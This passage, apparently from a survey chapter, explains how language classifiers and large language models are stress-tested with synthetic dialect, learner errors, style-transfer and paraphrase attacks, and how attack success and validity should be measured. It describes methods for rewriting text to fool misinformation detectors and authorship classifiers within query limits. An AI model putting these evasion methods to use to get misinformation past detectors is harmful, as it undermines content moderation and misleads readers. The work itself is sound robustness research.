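Suppose a classifier mislabels only the last of the film review's four versions, "the film don't have no dull scene", which the program writes 18% of the time. Over many draws, the stress test gives the review an average score of 0.82, while a search that tries all four versions gives it 0.

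Ziems and colleagues use "worst-case performances" to describe their results on text with unusually dense dialect, though a search using the same rules could find lower scores. The test doesn't quite measure average-case performance, because dialect features appear more often in its text than in most real writing.

Pan and colleagues applied grammar rules one at a time, wherever they fitted, in three sets of multiple-choice questions and ranked the rules by how much accuracy three language models lost. Moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered every model's accuracy, while dropping "the" rarely did. They then studied three damaging rules more closely: "it's" for "there is", a dropped "be" before a noun, and "y'all" for "you". On the questions where one of these applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost to the full dialect. The ranking is a step towards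 a search, but it covers whole datasets, whereas a search would choose features separately for each text.

Such a search would take little compute, since a sentence with room for ten features has only 1,024 versions (2¹⁰). But a search given the whole catalogue could mix dialects. It could produce "Y'all know that film give the critics pan", which combines features of Southern American English and Singapore English. The model might well fail on this sentence, but no community speaks that way.

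Ziems and colleagues deliberately created such a mixture, a pseudo-dialect containing every feature, but they used it as training data. Others have used the rules to train DADA adapters, small additions to a model that each handle one feature. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (2024) also mixes features from across German dialects, and states that its rules don't simulate any single dialect.

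Choosing one dialect in advance removes the most obvious mixtures, but others remain. eWAVE has a single entry for plural forms of "you", which covers "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", although a given dialect may use only one or two of them. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that programs following this entry put "y'all" where speakers would say "youse", and vice versa. A dialect also includes speakers of different ages and regions, and the ratings don't show which features one person would combine. A search makes this worse because it looks for unusual combinations.

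A tester who wants a worst-case result should limit the search to features that are common in one dialect, allow no more of them per sentence than appear in real writing, and ask speakers of that dialect to read the texts that fooled the classifier. The ordinary stress test, run with the same limits, can serve as the random baseline.

### What synthetic dialect leaves out

eWAVE covers grammar only, so a program based on it changes neither "apartment" to "flat" nor "color" to "colour". In reviews, dialect words can carry the opinion itself. The dictionary that the *VALUE* researchers built from tweets includes "dope" as a replacement for "rad", and a classifier that has rarely seen "dope" used as praise might misread it. Multi-VALUE would never reveal that failure.

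A rewritten review also keeps its original topic. Real speakers of a dialect may write about different films, places and events, and a classifier may handle those topics badly regardless of the grammar.

Speakers of a dialect also do not all write alike. They use more or fewer of its features depending on the audience, so someone who drops "are" in conversation may include it in a published review. The descriptions in eWAVE come largely from interviews, so they are a poor guide to how people spell and write.

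Some of the ratings may also be out of date. When Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate the features again, the new ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of the features. That figure probably overstates the problem if it counts ratings one step apart on the four-point scale as mismatches. But the linguists also considered many of the rewritten sentences exaggerated or old-fashioned. For example, the Irish version of one question began "Thou have any tips".

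The main argument for synthetic dialect is that it produces paired sentences. If a classifier makes more errors on real tweets by speakers of one dialect, the cause could be their grammar, vocabulary or topics, or a larger share of difficult tweets. In a pair, both sentences have the same content and correct label. If the rewriting has preserved the meaning and the classifier's label changes, the grammar is responsible.

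People can also write the pairs. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) uses more than 1,200 reasoning questions that people rewrote in African American English. Human rewriting captures more of how speakers write but costs far more than running a program. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends tools designed for dialect and tested with speakers, such as Multi-VALUE, though it acknowledges that Multi-VALUE has flaws.

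It remains unclear whether synthetic text makes models look worse or better than they are. For Indian English, Ziems and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost 5.7 points on synthetic questions and 4.1 on a version that speakers had corrected. They conclude that synthetic results set a lower bound on performance. But the corrected version started from the program's output, so it may still lack dialect features the program doesn't cover. Pan and colleagues cite later work in which human-written African American English caused larger losses than the Multi-VALUE version. A small loss on synthetic text therefore doesn't show that a classifier handles real speakers' writing well.

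### Tests on large language models

Recent benchmarks often use a language model to do the rewriting. *Trans-EnV*, the system whose learner English appeared in an earlier section, also covers 18 dialects. For each feature, a model follows written instructions to check whether the feature fits the sentence and then to apply it. A second model rejects changes that alter the meaning. The researchers rewrote six sets of questions and tested seven models. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, with averages across the dialects and across ten first languages for beginners:

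| Questions | Original | Dialects | Beginner English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 97.5 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.1 | 94.0 | 76.7 |
| WinoGrande (choosing what a sentence refers to) | 91.1 | 79.4 | 44.6 |

The largest losses the paper reports, 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English, appear to come from WinoGrande. On the other five sets, no model lost more than 3.4 points on average across the dialects, and a few scores rose. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. A score of 44.6% suggests that the rewriting damaged some questions or that some replies contained no usable answer.

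The model that checked meaning had a precision of 83.6%, so roughly one in six of the changes it accepted may have altered the meaning. Oh and colleagues traced one rewriting error to an example in the written instructions. The example was meant to show a change of tense, but it turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", and the rewriting model learned from it to delete expressions of time.

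*EnDive* (2025), by Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, covers 12 tasks and five dialects. GPT-4o rewrote each text after seeing three example sentences from eWAVE. The researchers then discarded rewritten texts that were too close to the original, so their results apply to heavily marked dialect. Native speakers gave a sample of the remaining texts average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7 for meaning, fluency and style.

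Gupta and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that models consistently do worse on dialect. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled film reviews without writing out its reasoning, it scored 91.9% on the African American English versions and 90.0% on the originals. With written reasoning, it scored 92.3% on the dialect versions and 93.1% on the originals. On a test of what pronouns refer to, its accuracy without written reasoning fell from 81.7% on the originals to 54.8% on the dialect versions. WinoGrande is the same kind of task, and this result raises the same doubt about whether the rewriting preserved the questions.

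Pan and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini with Multi-VALUE itself. They measured the share of correct answers in standard English that became wrong in dialect, which is equivalent to an attack success rate. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the general knowledge test, the rate ranged from 4.8% for Chicano English to 11.2% for Singapore English.

The rate for Gemma on the Singapore version was 21.6%, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%, so the rewriting must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. With four options per question, 34.1% isn't far above guessing, and a model that is partly guessing may change its answers after any rewording. A tester can check for this by also trying a paraphrase in standard English, since the dialect isn't the cause if the paraphrase changes as many answers.

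Real writers also make typing mistakes. When Liu and colleagues added typos to MMLU questions at the highest setting, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell by 4.9 points in standard English and by 4.7 in a version imitating Arabic-speaking beginners, so the harm from typos was almost fully added to the harm from learner English. For Llama 3 8B, typos lowered the score by 19.1 points in standard English but by only 5.5 in the learner version, which had already reduced it to 47.6. A weaker model can therefore seem to tolerate typos only because it was already doing badly without them.

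*DiaLLM* (2026) tests models with the older benchmarks VALUE and BESSTIE. BESSTIE, from 2025, covers sentiment and sarcasm in British, Indian and Australian English. Its sentiment classification task is closer to what a review classifier does than most of the question-answering tests are.

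## Rewriting whole sentences in another style

Programs that insert learner errors or dialect features edit a sentence in a few places, whereas a style-transfer program rewrites the whole sentence. A modern film review might come out sounding like a tweet or a Bible verse. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used such a program to build StyleAdv, an attack on classifiers. They argue that style doesn't affect the correct label in most tasks. If so, a classifier that changes its label when only the style has changed has made a mistake.

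### How StyleAdv works

StyleAdv leaves the rewriting to a program called STRAP. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built it for styles that have no ready-made collection of matching sentences. It works in three steps:

1. A paraphrasing model rewrites sentences from each style in plainer wording.
2. For each style, another model learns to turn the plain versions back into the originals.
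3. To restyle a new sentence, the program paraphrases it and passes the result to the model for the target style.

The first step, paraphrasing, removes much of the original style. A classifier trained to distinguish 11 styles correctly identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases.

StyleAdv uses STRAP to write versions of a text in five styles (Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics) and submits each one to the target classifier. If several versions get a wrong label, it keeps the one that a sentence encoder scores as closest to the original. If none does, it generates new versions and tries again, up to 50 queries. The search doesn't use the classifier's probabilities, so the classifier needs to return only a label.

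### Success rates

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a program that paraphrases a sentence to fit a grammatical template. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Qi and colleagues compared StyleAdv with SCPN, and the table shows each attack's success rate against BERT and two smaller related models.

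| Task | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| | StyleAdv | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| | StyleAdv | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| News topic | SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| | StyleAdv | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that hate speech is harder to attack because its abusive words are difficult to paraphrase. Replacing them might make the text no longer hateful.

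They also report that StyleAdv produces better English. One of their measures is perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. On film reviews, StyleAdv's perplexity was between 181 and 229, compared with 433 to 553 for SCPN. On news the two were nearly equal against BERT and ALBERT, and on hate speech SCPN did better against BERT (223 compared with 263). The measure may favour StyleAdv, because GPT-2 calculated the perplexity and STRAP also uses GPT-2 to generate text. Krishna and colleagues had already criticised perplexity because unnatural sentences made of common words can score well.

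The grammar checker LanguageTool found about 1.1 errors per text in StyleAdv's film reviews and more than three in SCPN's. The paper doesn't give a count for the original reviews, so it's unclear how many of those errors the rewriting added.

### Does a rewritten review keep its sentiment?

Some linguists doubt that anyone can separate style from meaning. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, notes that many style-transfer programs treat sentiment as a style and change it. Such a program would be useless for testing a sentiment classifier. Krishna and colleagues rejected that approach and designed STRAP to preserve meaning, but it often fails to do so. It rewrote "Knoxville aint for me" as "i don't know Knoxville", which turns an opinion into a statement of ignorance. It also replaced "importuned", an old word for "pestered", with "import", producing "hast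 thou ever tried to import him?"

Rewriting a review in biblical style can preserve its sentiment. Qi and colleagues show examples they made for a different attack, which plants a style as a trigger during the classifier's training. One review called a film "a shameless sham, calculated to cash in on the popularity of its stars". The new version calls it "a shameless device, devised to make money by the fame of the stars", which is just as negative. Another review praised "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth". It became "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth", which is still positive but no longer clearly describes a film.

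The adversarial examples did much worse. For each attack, Qi and colleagues randomly chose 200 altered film reviews that had fooled a classifier, and three people judged whether each one had the same sentiment as the original. The majority judged that the sentiment was the same in 49.5% of the reviews for StyleAdv, 43% for SCPN, and 3% for a third attack, which alters a numerical representation of the sentence and converts it back into text. With samples of 200, the gap between StyleAdv and SCPN could easily be due to chance.

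If these rates hold for BERT, StyleAdv's success rate on film reviews falls from 91.5% to about 45%, and SCPN's falls from 52.8% to about 23%. The true figures could be higher, because a search that rejected invalid versions and kept looking might find more valid ones. Nobody checked the hate speech or news examples, so their success rates remain uncorrected.

It's also unclear how much of the remaining effect is due to style. In the paper's main example, the original review calls a film "an eye-opener". The four versions that the classifier labelled correctly all contain "great eye-opener". The tweet version, the only one it got wrong, leaves out "great" and doesn't read much like a tweet. STRAP often misses its target style. When Krishna and colleagues used it to convert sentences among 11 styles, a classifier recognised the intended style in 48.4% of the results. Plain paraphrases would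 serve as a control, as in a dialect test, and STRAP's first step already produces them.

### How a search selects faulty paraphrases

A search that keeps every paraphrase that changes the classifier's label will collect both the classifier's mistakes and paraphrases whose sentiment has really changed. Suppose a program writes 100 versions of favourable reviews, and 80 are still favourable. The classifier wrongly labels 16 of those 80 as negative and correctly labels 18 of the other 20 as negative. All 34 count as successes for the attack, but only the first 16 (47%) are valid.

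Now suppose a better classifier mislabels only four of the 80 and treats the other 20 as before. The attack then has 22 successes, and its validity rate falls to 18% (four of 22) because the classifier improved.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If each version independently has a 20% chance of reversing the sentiment, the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even a perfect classifier would then appear to fail on 89% of the reviews. The effect would be smaller with real paraphrases, which are not independent because errors tend to recur across versions of a difficult sentence.

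People have also judged the output of STRAP and SCPN before any attack selected from it. Krishna and colleagues found that 79.3% of STRAP's conversions between modern English and Shakespeare were paraphrases of the input when the program always chose the most likely next word, and 54.0% were when it chose more randomly. StyleAdv needs some randomness to produce new versions, but Qi and colleagues don't say how much they used. Iyyer and colleagues found that about 82% of SCPN's outputs were paraphrases.

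These figures are higher than the validity rates of 49.5% and 43%, as expected if the search tends to select faulty paraphrases. The comparison is rough because the sentences were different and because a text can keep its sentiment without being a full paraphrase.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked an older classifier with SCPN and found a validity rate of 77.1% on film reviews, compared with 43% in the later study. The older classifier was weaker, so more of its wrong labels may have been real mistakes. Iyyer and colleagues also removed paraphrases that were too different from the original. Even so, one of the successful attacks they published dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review.

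A tester can measure how often rewriting changes a text's correct label by having readers label a random sample of all the rewritten texts, including those that didn't fool the classifier.

### Rephrasing under a query limit

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) use newer language models for the rewriting and try to change no more than necessary. Their program, TREPAT, splits a text into short fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. It then breaks the rephrasing into separate changes. For example, a model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT treats this as three changes and can apply any combination of them.

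A beam search chooses among the changes, keeping five versions of the text. Unlike StyleAdv, it needs the classifier's probabilities. The researchers allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

The table shows how often BERT changed its label in tests of TREPAT on four misinformation tasks. "Whole rephrasings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the language model's output without breaking it up.

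| Task | Average length | Best word-level attack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 6.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Extremely partisan news | 709 words | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

Rephrasing whole sentences changed more labels than making separate changes, but preserved less of the meaning. On the propaganda task, rephrased sentences averaged 0.54 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well meaning was preserved, compared with 0.71 for separate changes. Classifiers built from Gemma, a newer language model with up to seven billion parameters, were not consistently more robust than BERT.

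Przybyła and colleagues also compared plain rephrasing with a change of style, a comparison that is missing for StyleAdv. Asking for informal wording worked best on three of the tasks, and asking for formal wording worked best on rumours, which come from Twitter, so the most effective style always differed from the original. But the gains were modest. On propaganda, the combined score for changing the label and preserving the text rose from 0.242 with plain rephrasing to 0.263 with informal wording.

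Two linguists compared pairs of successful examples, one from TREPAT and one from the best word-level attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They found it more natural on three tasks but not on fact-checking, where they preferred it only 40% of the time. These are relative judgments, so they don't measure what share of TREPAT's texts kept their true label. That matters for fact-checking, where a small edit to a claim can change whether it is true.

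Large language models used as fake-news detectors without special training are also vulnerable. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested them on articles rewritten in other styles. On one news dataset, a Llama model was about 37% accurate on two of the four adversarial sets and 59% on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, so 37% suggests that the model judged many articles by their style and was systematically wrong. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to its accuracy when the style sounded unreliable, but not when it sounded reliable.

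### Sentence rewriting compared with word-level changes

Word-level changes give a tester more control than whole-sentence rewrites. If a classifier changes its label when "works" becomes "work", the cause is clear. A rewritten sentence may differ in vocabulary, word order and content at once, which makes the cause harder to identify. Rewriting programs also don't reliably follow instructions. For example, SCPN's output matched the requested template only 51.6% of the time. TREPAT recovers some control by separating the changes.

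This lack of control makes style transfer a poor way to test dialect. One of STRAP's 11 styles comes from tweets in African American English. In that style, STRAP rewrote "It's a good thing you don't have bus fare" as "It's a good thing u aint gettin no ticket", which mixes a dialect feature with texting abbreviations and changes the content. If a classifier failed on that sentence, the tester couldn't tell whether the grammar was responsible. Multi-VALUE avoids this problem because its rules change only the grammar.

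Rewriting the whole sentence usually produces more believable grammar than replacing individual words. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for GPT models, includes film reviews turned into Shakespearean English word by word. One begins "the emotions art raw and shall strike a nerve", although Shakespeare used "art" only with "thou". Przybyła and colleagues likewise found errors such as "they knows" in word-level attacks and fewer in TREPAT's output. But hardly anyone writes film reviews in biblical English, so StyleAdv's success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter an error. Formal and informal rewrites are more realistic.

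The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting whole sentences preserves meaning better than changing individual words. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the texts from nine word-level attacks and to 88.8% of the originals. StyleAdv's 49.5% looks much worse, but that study didn't test unaltered reviews, so we don't know how often its readers would have disagreed with the original labels anyway. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark, put both kinds of attack through the same filtering, which ended with checks by five people per text. For film reviews, it discarded 89.5% of SCPN's examples and between 86.6% and 90.7% of those from five word-level attacks, so neither approach was clearly better by that standard.

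The number of queries a word-level attack needs depends on the length of the text. With a 700-word article, an attack that first ranks the words by deleting each in turn uses up a limit of 50 queries before it has tried any replacements, and two of the three word-level attacks in the TREPAT study had no success on long news articles. With a limit of 250 queries, a word-level attack overtook TREPAT. Sentence rewriting needs fewer queries but more computation, because a language model has to write every version. It also takes more work to check, because a reader has to compare whole sentences.

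### Classifiers that identify an author

Some classifiers use style as evidence for the label. An authorship classifier, for example, identifies a text's author from habits such as sentence length and the frequency of "by" or "that". Rewriting the text does not change who originally wrote it, so the true label stays the same. But heavy rewriting may remove all the evidence for that label, and a wrong answer then does not show a flaw in the classifier. Requiring the true label to stay the same is therefore not enough to make such a test fair.

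Many people who disguise their writing style want to protect their privacy. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) credits Brennan and colleagues with showing in 2012 that people can evade authorship classifiers and, less successfully, imitate another author. Imitation is harder than evasion because the classifier must choose one particular wrong author rather than any wrong author.

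Later programs automated the disguise, often by checking each change against their own authorship classifier. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, 2021) tested whether the disguised text also misleads other classifiers. They ran Mutant-X, a program that replaces words using a genetic algorithm, on passages of about 500 words. Each classifier chose among five authors.

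| Classifier guiding the changes | Success against the same type | Average success against 11 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 18.3% |
| Random forest | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Ensemble | 71.9% | 38.0% |

The 93.7% comes from attacking the same classifier that guided the changes, while the other two figures in that column are averages over retrained copies. Without that case, the support vector machine's average drops from 18.3% to about 11%. The attack succeeded only 1.6% of the time against a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

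Haroon and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in the features each classifier relies on. The support vector machine gave most weight to words such as "by", "and" and "was", while the random forest relied more on "is", "had" and the frequency of the letter "a". Changing a text to fool one classifier can therefore leave the features used by the other intact.

The ensemble combines ten small classifiers, each using 30 randomly chosen features, and takes a majority vote. To mislead it, Mutant-X has to change a wider range of writing habits, so the disguise works better against other classifiers. It also alters the text more, with an average similarity to the original of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the other two. Even with the ensemble, most attempts failed, so someone whose disguise works against one classifier has little assurance that it will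 work against another.

### Traces of a writer's native language

Other classifiers try to identify a writer's native language from their English. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, tested whether this depends on learner errors, which a grammar checker would remove. They took 450 learner essays, 50 for each of nine native languages, hid names and non-English words, and asked GPT-4o to choose the writer's native language. The last column of the table shows how far the wording of each version differs from the experts' corrections.

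| Version of the essay | Accuracy | Difference from the experts' version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 13.0% |
| Minimal corrections by experts | 85.1% | – |
| Minimal corrections by a program | 84.2% | 9.7% |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 26.3% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 54.2% |

Correcting the errors lowered the classifier's score by less than five points, so its predictions must have relied on more than the errors. One Hindi speaker wrote "Every English learner searches the way how to learn english" and often began sentences with "As we know". Minimal correction fixed the grammar but left most of the phrasing, and GPT-4o still classified the writer's native language as Hindi. The paraphrase began "Every English learner seeks ways to improve their skills" and used "As we know" less often, and GPT-4o classified the writer's native language as Chinese.

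A single request for a paraphrase removed most of the traces, even though no one searched for changes that would mislead the classifier. Accuracy still stayed well above the 11% or so expected from guessing among nine languages. With a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, accuracy fell similarly, from 75.6% to 25.3%.

Because so much of the evidence lies in phrasing, which inserted errors leave out, real essays are safer for testing a native-language classifier.

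Accuracy also varied by language. GPT-4o correctly identified 48% of the Spanish speakers from their paraphrased essays, apparently because it tended to answer "Spanish" by default. Qwen3.6-Plus tended to default to "Chinese". A tester who looks only at accuracy for each language could mistake such default guesses for evidence that traces of the writer's first language survived paraphrasing.

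## Scoring an attack and finding the cause of a failure

In the invented film-review test from the first section, the classifier labelled 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and a search turned 270 of those into errors. Suppose the tester also makes random changes of the same kind and in the same amount, and these turn 45 of the 900 into errors. Readers then judge the 270 misclassified reviews from the search and find that 216 (80%) kept their meaning and correct label.

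| Figure | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% | Performance on the unaltered reviews |
| Attack success rate | 270 ÷ 900 | 30% | How often the search produced an apparent failure |
| Accuracy under attack | 630 ÷ 1,000 | 63% | Performance after the attack, including the original mistakes |
| Random-change rate | 45 ÷ 900 | 5% | How often such changes cause errors when nobody selects them |
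| Validity rate | 216 ÷ 270 | 80% | The share of apparent failures that are real |
| Corrected success rate | 216 ÷ 900 | 24% | How often the search produced a confirmed failure |

The corrected success rate is the success rate multiplied by the validity rate (0.30 × 0.80). This rate may miss some failures, because the search stopped on each of the 54 invalid reviews once the label changed, and it might have found a valid change if it had continued. Readers should check the 45 random failures too, since random changes can also alter a review's meaning.

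The gap between 30% for selected changes and 5% for random ones shows how much the damage depends on selection. If the rates were 30% and 28%, almost any change of this kind would cause about as much damage, and ordinary writers would often run into the problem. The 5% rate estimates how often they do only if the tester drew the changes at the rates found in real writing. Otherwise it is only a baseline for the search, like the random word endings in the Morpheus experiments.

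With 900 reviews, the 30% has a margin of error of about three percentage points and the 5% has one of about one and a half. If readers judge only 100 of the 270 altered reviews and accept 80, the corrected rate could plausibly be from 22% to 26%, before accounting for the uncertainty in the 30%.

### Why testers need both the average and the worst case

In *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, Tan and colleagues compare worst-case tests to boundary value testing in software engineering, where testers try values at the extremes of the range a program should handle. Their average-case and worst-case tests draw on the same altered versions of each text and use the same measure, so any gap between their scores comes from which versions are selected.

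An average-case test requires data on how often each change occurs in real writing, while a worst-case test requires only a list of possible changes. A tester can therefore run a worst-case test for a dialect whose features linguists have described but not counted.

Tan and colleagues recommend setting pass marks in advance and expressing the worst-case mark as a relative difference from the average case. In the invented test, accuracy is 63% under attack and 85.5% under random changes, assuming the random changes correct none of the classifier's existing mistakes. The relative difference is 26% (22.5 ÷ 85.5). If the tester counts only the 216 valid failures, accuracy under attack is 68.4% and the relative difference is 20%. A tester should not rely on the relative difference alone, because a classifier that scores 60% on average and 57% in the worst case has a relative difference of only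 5% but is less accurate on both measures than the classifier in the invented test.

Tan and colleagues want linguists, teachers and students' representatives to help set the requirements for programs that mark students' work in Singapore. They also advise regulators to hide their tests from developers, who might otherwise tune a system to pass them.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

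One attack can have several success rates, depending on which texts the researchers count. Suppose the search in the invented test also changed the labels of 60 of the 100 reviews that the classifier had originally got wrong. Suppose too that 450 of the 900 correctly labelled reviews were negative, and that the search made the classifier label 180 of those positive.

| Texts counted | Calculation | Success rate |
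|---|---|---|
| Reviews first labelled correctly | 270 ÷ 900 | 30% |
| All reviews, counting only new errors | 270 ÷ 1,000 | 27% |
| All reviews, counting any changed label | 330 ÷ 1,000 | 33% |
| Negative reviews first labelled correctly | 180 ÷ 450 | 40% |

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) uses the last two methods in BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its "untargeted" test counts any changed decision, while its "targeted" test covers only misinformation that the classifier had correctly identified, because a hostile writer would want to get that through.

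The cap on changes can matter even more. When Yin and colleagues loosened it on MNLI, the greedy search's average success rate rose from about 29% to about 70%.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the search from that of the allowed changes. They attacked the same BERT model on 500 short film reviews, taking replacement words from three sources: words with similar numerical representations, HowNet (a database that breaks word meanings into basic units) and WordNet. The table shows the success rates for four of their searches, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

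| Search | Similar representations | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

The best search in the first column succeeded less than half as often as the worst search in either of the other columns. A looser source of words can therefore make a new search look better than it is, as in the comparison of TextFooler with GeneticAttack.

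Particle swarm keeps 60 altered versions of a text and combines them with the most damaging ones found so far. In the first column, it needed almost 14 times as many queries as beam search to reach the same success rate. On the much longer Yelp reviews, a greedy search succeeded 33.7% of the time with an average of 189 queries, while particle swarm succeeded 47.2% of the time with an average of 20,279. The ranking of the searches also changes with the query limit, because the slower ones overtake the faster ones only when given enough queries. Reporting success rates at several limits would let readers use the limit closest to their own situation.

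*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports attack success rates of 30% to 78% against widely used open models. The rates varied with the attack but differed little between the four datasets.

Researchers also check validity in different ways, if at all. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) concludes that the automatic checks on meaning and grammar in such attacks are "highly insufficient". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word substitutions and used the results to calculate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. If only 4% of the 270 failures in the invented test were valid, the corrected success rate would be 1.2%. If 93% were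 valid, as Mozes and colleagues found for TextFooler, the rate would be 28%, but their readers judged sentiment, not meaning.

Przybyła and colleagues avoid a pass mark for meaning by building similarity into the score. For each text, BODEGA calculates

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity,

where confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not, and the two similarities run from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average over all texts. In one example, an attack tried 26 versions of a sentence and found that changing "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left" made a classifier stop labelling it as propaganda.

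A combined score avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it can hide large differences between attacks. An attack that changes 80% of the labels with an average similarity product of 0.4 scores 0.32, and so does one that changes 40% with a product of 0.8. Character similarity can also stay high when a small change alters the meaning. Removing "a" from "There are a few good jokes" still leaves a similarity of about 0.93. The semantic measure, which its developers trained partly on contradictions, may detect some of these cases, but it cannot replace readers' judgments of the label.

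### A minimum report

A success rate is open to checking and comparison if the tester publishes the following:

- the classifier's version and, for a large language model, the instruction and the treatment of replies with no usable label
- the number of texts, the number first labelled correctly, and the results for each true label
- the allowed changes and their source, the cap, and the average share of words changed
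- the search, the query limit, and the average number of queries, including those spent on failed attacks
- the random-change rate under the same rules and cap
- the number of altered texts that readers judged, the questions they answered, the validity rate and the corrected success rate
- the margin of error for each rate
- the altered texts themselves, with their labels.

To compare two classifiers, the tester should run a new search against each one and also calculate the rates on the texts that both classifiers had labelled correctly. To compare two attacks, the tester should keep the classifier, texts, rules, cap and query limit the same.

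Results for each label matter because an overall rate can hide errors concentrated in one label. Zhu and colleagues report missed toxic comments separately from harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic. After training on a balanced set of altered comments, their DistilBERT model still flagged 53% of the altered harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy implies that it missed about 16% of the toxic ones.

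### Testing one type of error at a time

A corrected success rate measures how often a classifier fails but doesn't explain why. Counting the errors in successful attacks is a poor way to find the cause, because a search tends to use the error types with the most alternatives, as with Yin and colleagues' counts.

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* uses a cleaner method, with a separate copy of the dataset for each of three error types and one error inserted per sentence where possible. A tester can do the same with reviews, counting only those in which the error could occur. If agreement errors flip the prediction on 30 of 600 suitable reviews and missing articles flip it on 17 of 850, the rates are 5% and 2%.

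Some failures need two errors together, so testing single errors will miss them. To find them, a tester can start from a successful attack and undo its changes one at a time. An invented example in the section on learner errors ended with "The story moving quickly and the actors bring real heat to a simple plot", where "moving" had replaced "moves" and "heat" had replaced "warmth". The tester restores "warmth" and queries the classifier again. If the label is still wrong, "moving" is enough to cause the failure. If the label is right, the tester restores "moves" and tests "heat" alone. If neither change causes the failure alone, the classifier fails only on the combination.

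Versions that did not change the classifier's label also help find the cause of a failure. In the same sentence, "moving" changed the label but "moved" and "move" did not, so a tester would look for something specific to "moving", such as the loss of the sentence's main verb.

A tester comparing types of error should keep the number of errors fixed or vary it in known steps. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) used pairs of faulty and corrected sentences to train four programs to turn correct sentences into faulty ones, each inserting errors at a different rate. On MMLU questions, grammatical mistakes lowered large language models' scores less than other kinds of noise did.

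### Comparing real sentences with their corrections

Errors inserted into a sentence may not be the ones learners would make there. Using real learner sentences paired with their corrections avoids this problem. Yin and colleagues' experiment with hidden words used about 12,500 such pairs from NUCLE, with the two sentences in each pair differing by a single word.

To test a classifier this way, a tester submits both sentences in each pair and counts how often only one gets the right label. These results for 1,000 pairs are invented:

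| | Corrected version right | Corrected version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's version right | 860 | 20 |
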